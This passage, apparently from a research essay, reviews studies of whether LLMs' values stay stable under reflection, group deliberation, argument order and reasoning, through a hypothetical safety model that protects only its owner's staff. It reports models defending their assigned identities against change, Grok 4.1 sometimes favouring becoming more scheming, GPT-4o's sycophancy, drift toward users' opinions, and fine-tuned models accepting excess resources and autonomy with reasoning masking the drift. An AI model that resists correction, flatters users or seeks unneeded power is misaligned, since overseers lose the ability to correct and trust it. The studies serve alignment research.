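The differences between companies are good evidence that training shapes what models say about themselves. They are weaker evidence about attractors, the values models might settle on after repeated reflection, because none of the models was changed. Models that start with different values could still end up with the same ones. To find out whether they do, someone would have to make the changes each model asked for, ask it again, and repeat this many times.

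The scoring also makes the result hard to apply to partial care. It counts "obedient" and "submissive" as aligned and "autonomous" as misaligned, so a model devoted to A and indifferent to everyone else could score very well. Because the question doesn't specify who would be harmed, such a model could also sincerely object to becoming more harmful if it took "harmful" to mean harmful to A's staff.

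Self-reports can show what a model says about itself, whether it gives the same answer when asked again, and how its answers change between versions. Grok 4.1 gave becoming more scheming the lowest rating in some runs and the highest in others, so it probably has no settled view on it. A bad answer is also a useful warning, since it suggests that training hasn't even taught the model what it is supposed to say.

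A good answer is less informative. GPT-4o's answers opposed making it more sycophantic, although many people have criticised it for flattering its users. The post attributes both the flattery and the disapproval of it to training. A self-report would be stronger evidence if it had consequences. The 22 models were only filling in a questionnaire, but the engineer was ready to make the edit she offered A's model, so the model's refusal had consequences for the tenants.

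Another questionnaire, in 2026, tested whether models would keep an identity that contradicts itself. Five models received system prompts that defined them as, for example, their weights, their character or a single conversation. Some prompts contained deliberate contradictions. One stated both that the model could care about things beyond the conversation and that caring requires something that persists. Each model then rated how much it would like to exchange its identity for various others.

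On average, the models rated every consistent identity above its contradictory version. But they rated a contradictory identity much higher if it was the one they already had. That identity got the highest average rating across the five models in 36 of 48 set-ups and the second-highest in the rest. Most of this effect came from GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, which preferred their own identity in every set-up. GPT-4o rarely mentioned the contradictions, and Grok 4.3 noticed them mainly in the alternatives. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions in its own prompt. Sometimes it rejected the identity because of them, and sometimes it called them productive or set the contradictory sentences aside as planted and endorsed the rest.

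A's model could respond to the engineer in the same way. It believes that suffering is a reason to help, but also that only the staff's suffering counts. If it noticed the conflict, it might cleverly defend its view instead of changing it. However, the models that responded this way were defending a prompt they had received in the same conversation, and may just have been deferring to whoever wrote it. Values that come from training could be easier or harder to give up.

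### Deliberating in groups

A model that reflects alone has to answer only its own objections. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested whether discussion changes a model's moral judgments. They had two or three copies of the same model discuss a dilemma for six rounds and asked them to reach a consensus. Each copy then privately rated how acceptable the action was. The researchers compared these ratings with those of models that had thought about the dilemma alone.

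In the dilemmas that involved directly harming one person to save several, such as the footbridge case, all six models found the harm more acceptable in groups than alone, although for GPT-4.1 the difference was clear only in groups of three. Groups of people shift in the same direction.

Groups could become more accepting of such harm because they care more equally about everyone, or because they mind causing harm less. To distinguish these explanations, Keshmirian and colleagues used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which separately measures *impartial beneficence* (equal concern for all people, including strangers) and *instrumental harm* (willingness to hurt some people to help others). Groups endorsed impartial beneficence significantly more than single models did when all six models were pooled. When each model was analyzed separately, the difference was significant only for GPT-4.1,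 Llama 3.3 and QwQ.

The paper's text describes an increase in impartial beneficence for those three models, but its table gives the change as a negative number. The text and table agree if the table subtracts the groups' scores from the single models' scores. But then the table also implies that, for five of the six models, groups were less willing than single models to accept instrumental harm, which is hard to reconcile with the groups' responses to the dilemmas. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the finding is only tentative evidence that discussion makes models more impartial.

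The copies may also be agreeing with each other more than weighing reasons. One discussion in the paper is about a parent whom an enemy doctor forces to choose which of two children he will experiment on. The copies' successive ratings of the choice, on a scale from 1 to 7, are 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. Each speaker praises the one before and adds another reason on the same side. Copies that talk like this could move each other far in whichever direction the first one leaned. Two copies of A's model might start by saying that the tenants are really B's responsibility and end by praising each other's judgment on the matter. Keshmirian and colleagues leave varying a group's starting positions to later work.

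Even a real gain in impartiality might not last if the principal disliked it. The paper mentions research from 2016 in which people generally thought that self-driving cars should save as many lives as possible, but were much less willing to buy one that didn't put its passengers first. A could feel the same about a safety system that decided after reflection to share the fan, and retrain it.

### When the order of the arguments matters

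A model's values after reflection are easier to predict if they don't depend on how the reflection happens to go. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) checked this in 48,000 simulated conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. It used 200 dilemmas, half from everyday life and half of a kind an AI agent might face. Each came with one reason for an action and one against it. A simulated user gave the two reasons in either order, in one message or two, then asked what to do. Another model rated the advice on a scale from "definitely do not do it" to "definitely do it".

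The four models reasoned well in that talk about the weather didn't affect their advice, while relevant new facts generally did. But reversing the order of the two reasons reversed the recommendation in 13 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and splitting the reasons between two messages did so in 10 to 24 per cent. The models tended to favour whichever reason came last. On average this tendency was significant only when the reasons came in separate messages, so a model that sees all the arguments together may weigh them more evenly.

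Tennant and colleagues chose dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, and close decisions are the easiest to change. A's model gives up almost nothing by warning the tenants, so its verdict on warning them might change less easily than its verdict on sharing the fan.

The models' advice also moved towards the user's opinion when the user stated one. The average shift was between 2 and 6.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 Pro and the two Gemini models, and wasn't significant for Claude. The models that shifted more also used more language that justified what the user already wanted. If the engineer reveals to A's model that she hopes it will warn the tenants, it may reach that conclusion and give persuasive reasons for it, and she may learn little about what it would have concluded without knowing this.

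Sensitivity to order is a deeper problem for the idea of reflective stability, because it means that reflection may have no single endpoint. Suppose *x* is how strongly A's model leans towards sharing the fan, from −1 (keep it on the third floor) to +1 (share it). Each argument the model considers moves its leaning according to the rule

*x*(new) = 0.4 × *x*(old) + 0.6 × *c*,

where *c* is +1 for "the tenants can suffer too" and −1 for "A installed the system for its own staff". The model starts at 0. If it hears about the tenants' suffering first, its leaning goes to 0.6 and then to −0.36, and it keeps the fan. If it hears the arguments in the other order, it goes to −0.6 and then to 0.36, and it shares.

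More reflection doesn't make the model's leaning settle. If the model keeps going over the two arguments in turn, its leaning ends up swinging between about 0.43 and −0.43, so what it does depends on when it stops thinking. The order of the arguments would make no difference if each one added a fixed amount to the leaning. The numbers are invented, but a model that gives extra weight to the latest argument could behave this way.

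Something similar happened to Gemini-3 Pro in Stroganov's experiment. In one happiness run it described itself as a Weaver, then switched to Gardener on the grounds that a tapestry is dead, then dropped Gardener on the grounds that a Gardener has too much to manage. Each criticism made some sense, but together they led it back to describing itself as a Weaver at rounds 14 and 19.

A model that favours the first argument has the opposite problem. It might reach an early conclusion and then judge every later argument by it, like the people in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study who endorsed principles that fitted the verdicts they had already given. Its values would settle, but they would depend on where it began. One copy of A's model could end up impartial and another partial, and each could keep its values after examining them again, so both values would be reflectively stable.

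The engineer could find out how serious this is by running the reflection a hundred times with the arguments shuffled. If the model decided to share the fan in 98 runs, she could fairly treat that as its conclusion. If it did so in 55, whoever chose the order of the arguments would often determine the model's values.

### Better answers from the same weights

Reflection might also improve what a model says without changing what it is inclined to do. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found an example in Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers or reply at once. Kaplan trained copies of the model on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers in each copy's training data, and then asked them all questions unrelated to medicine, such as whether they would accept more resources, access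 or autonomy than a task needed.

The table shows how many percentage points the share of acceptable answers to these questions fell compared with a copy trained only on correct medical advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

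The copy trained on 75 per cent harmful answers looked as good as the copy trained on none when reasoning was on, but was far worse when reasoning was off. It gave harmful answers to 42 per cent of new medical questions when it replied immediately and to 2 per cent when it reasoned first. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase, behaved much like Qwen with reasoning off.

A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the shift. Meaningless text in place of the reasoning seemed to hide about half as much as the model's own reasoning did, though Kaplan is less certain of that estimate. If it is right, part of the improvement didn't come from considering reasons. The model's reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so it wasn't covering up bad intentions.

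Kaplan concludes that training had changed the model's disposition and that reasoning kept the change out of its answers. He supports this with readings of the model's internal activity, which shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. But he took those readings with reasoning switched off, so they correspond to the quick answers and can't show what happens while the model reasons. The results could also mean that the model has one disposition for quick answers and another for considered ones. Either way, reasoning didn't change the weights, so its effects don't carry over to the next conversation.

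This could matter a lot in A's building. A gas leak calls for a fast response, so A might switch reasoning off to save a few seconds. The engineer could test the model with reasoning on, see it warn both floors every time, then find after a real leak that it had warned only one. The same doubt applies to Mazeika's exchange rates between lives, which were closer to equal when models reasoned first.

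Reasoning doesn't always improve a model's answers. Kaplan describes 2025 work in which Chua and colleagues trained a larger Qwen model on similar medical advice. It still gave misaligned answers with reasoning on, often after a harmless-sounding justification. So reasoning can lead a model to behave better than it otherwise would after its training, but a model can also reason first and then act against its own stated values, as in the pseudo-deliberation research discussed earlier. Nobody has yet worked out what determines which of these happens.

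### The test nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have trained a model to care for one party, had it examine its reasons for doing so, and then measured how it treated outsiders. Some of the training experiments did part of this. Both Kumar and colleagues and Dubiński and colleagues changed how models treated people and measured how far the change spread, but never asked the models to examine or defend the change. Kutasov and colleagues included moral reasoning in their training examples, but they weren't trying to correct care for a single party.

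Stroganov's models had plenty of freedom to revise themselves, but nobody had trained them to be partial, and Stroganov mainly studied what they wrote. Kaplan compared the same trained model with and without reasoning, which is a large part of what the test requires. But his model reasoned about the question it was given, not about its own values, and it was trained to harm the people it advised rather than to protect some people and ignore others.

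The engineer could run the missing test by adding a step to her experiment with copies trained on the same gas leaks. Between the training and the simulated leak, she would ask each copy why it protects the staff and take it through the arguments for and against protecting the tenants, in a different order each time. Each copy would then write down its conclusions, and she would put them in its prompt or train the copy on them, because otherwise the reflection would not carry over to the next conversation.

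She would need another set of copies that spent just as long thinking about something unrelated, because even meaningless text seems to have changed the answers of Kaplan's model. She would stage the leak both with and without reasoning, and count the warnings on both floors as before.
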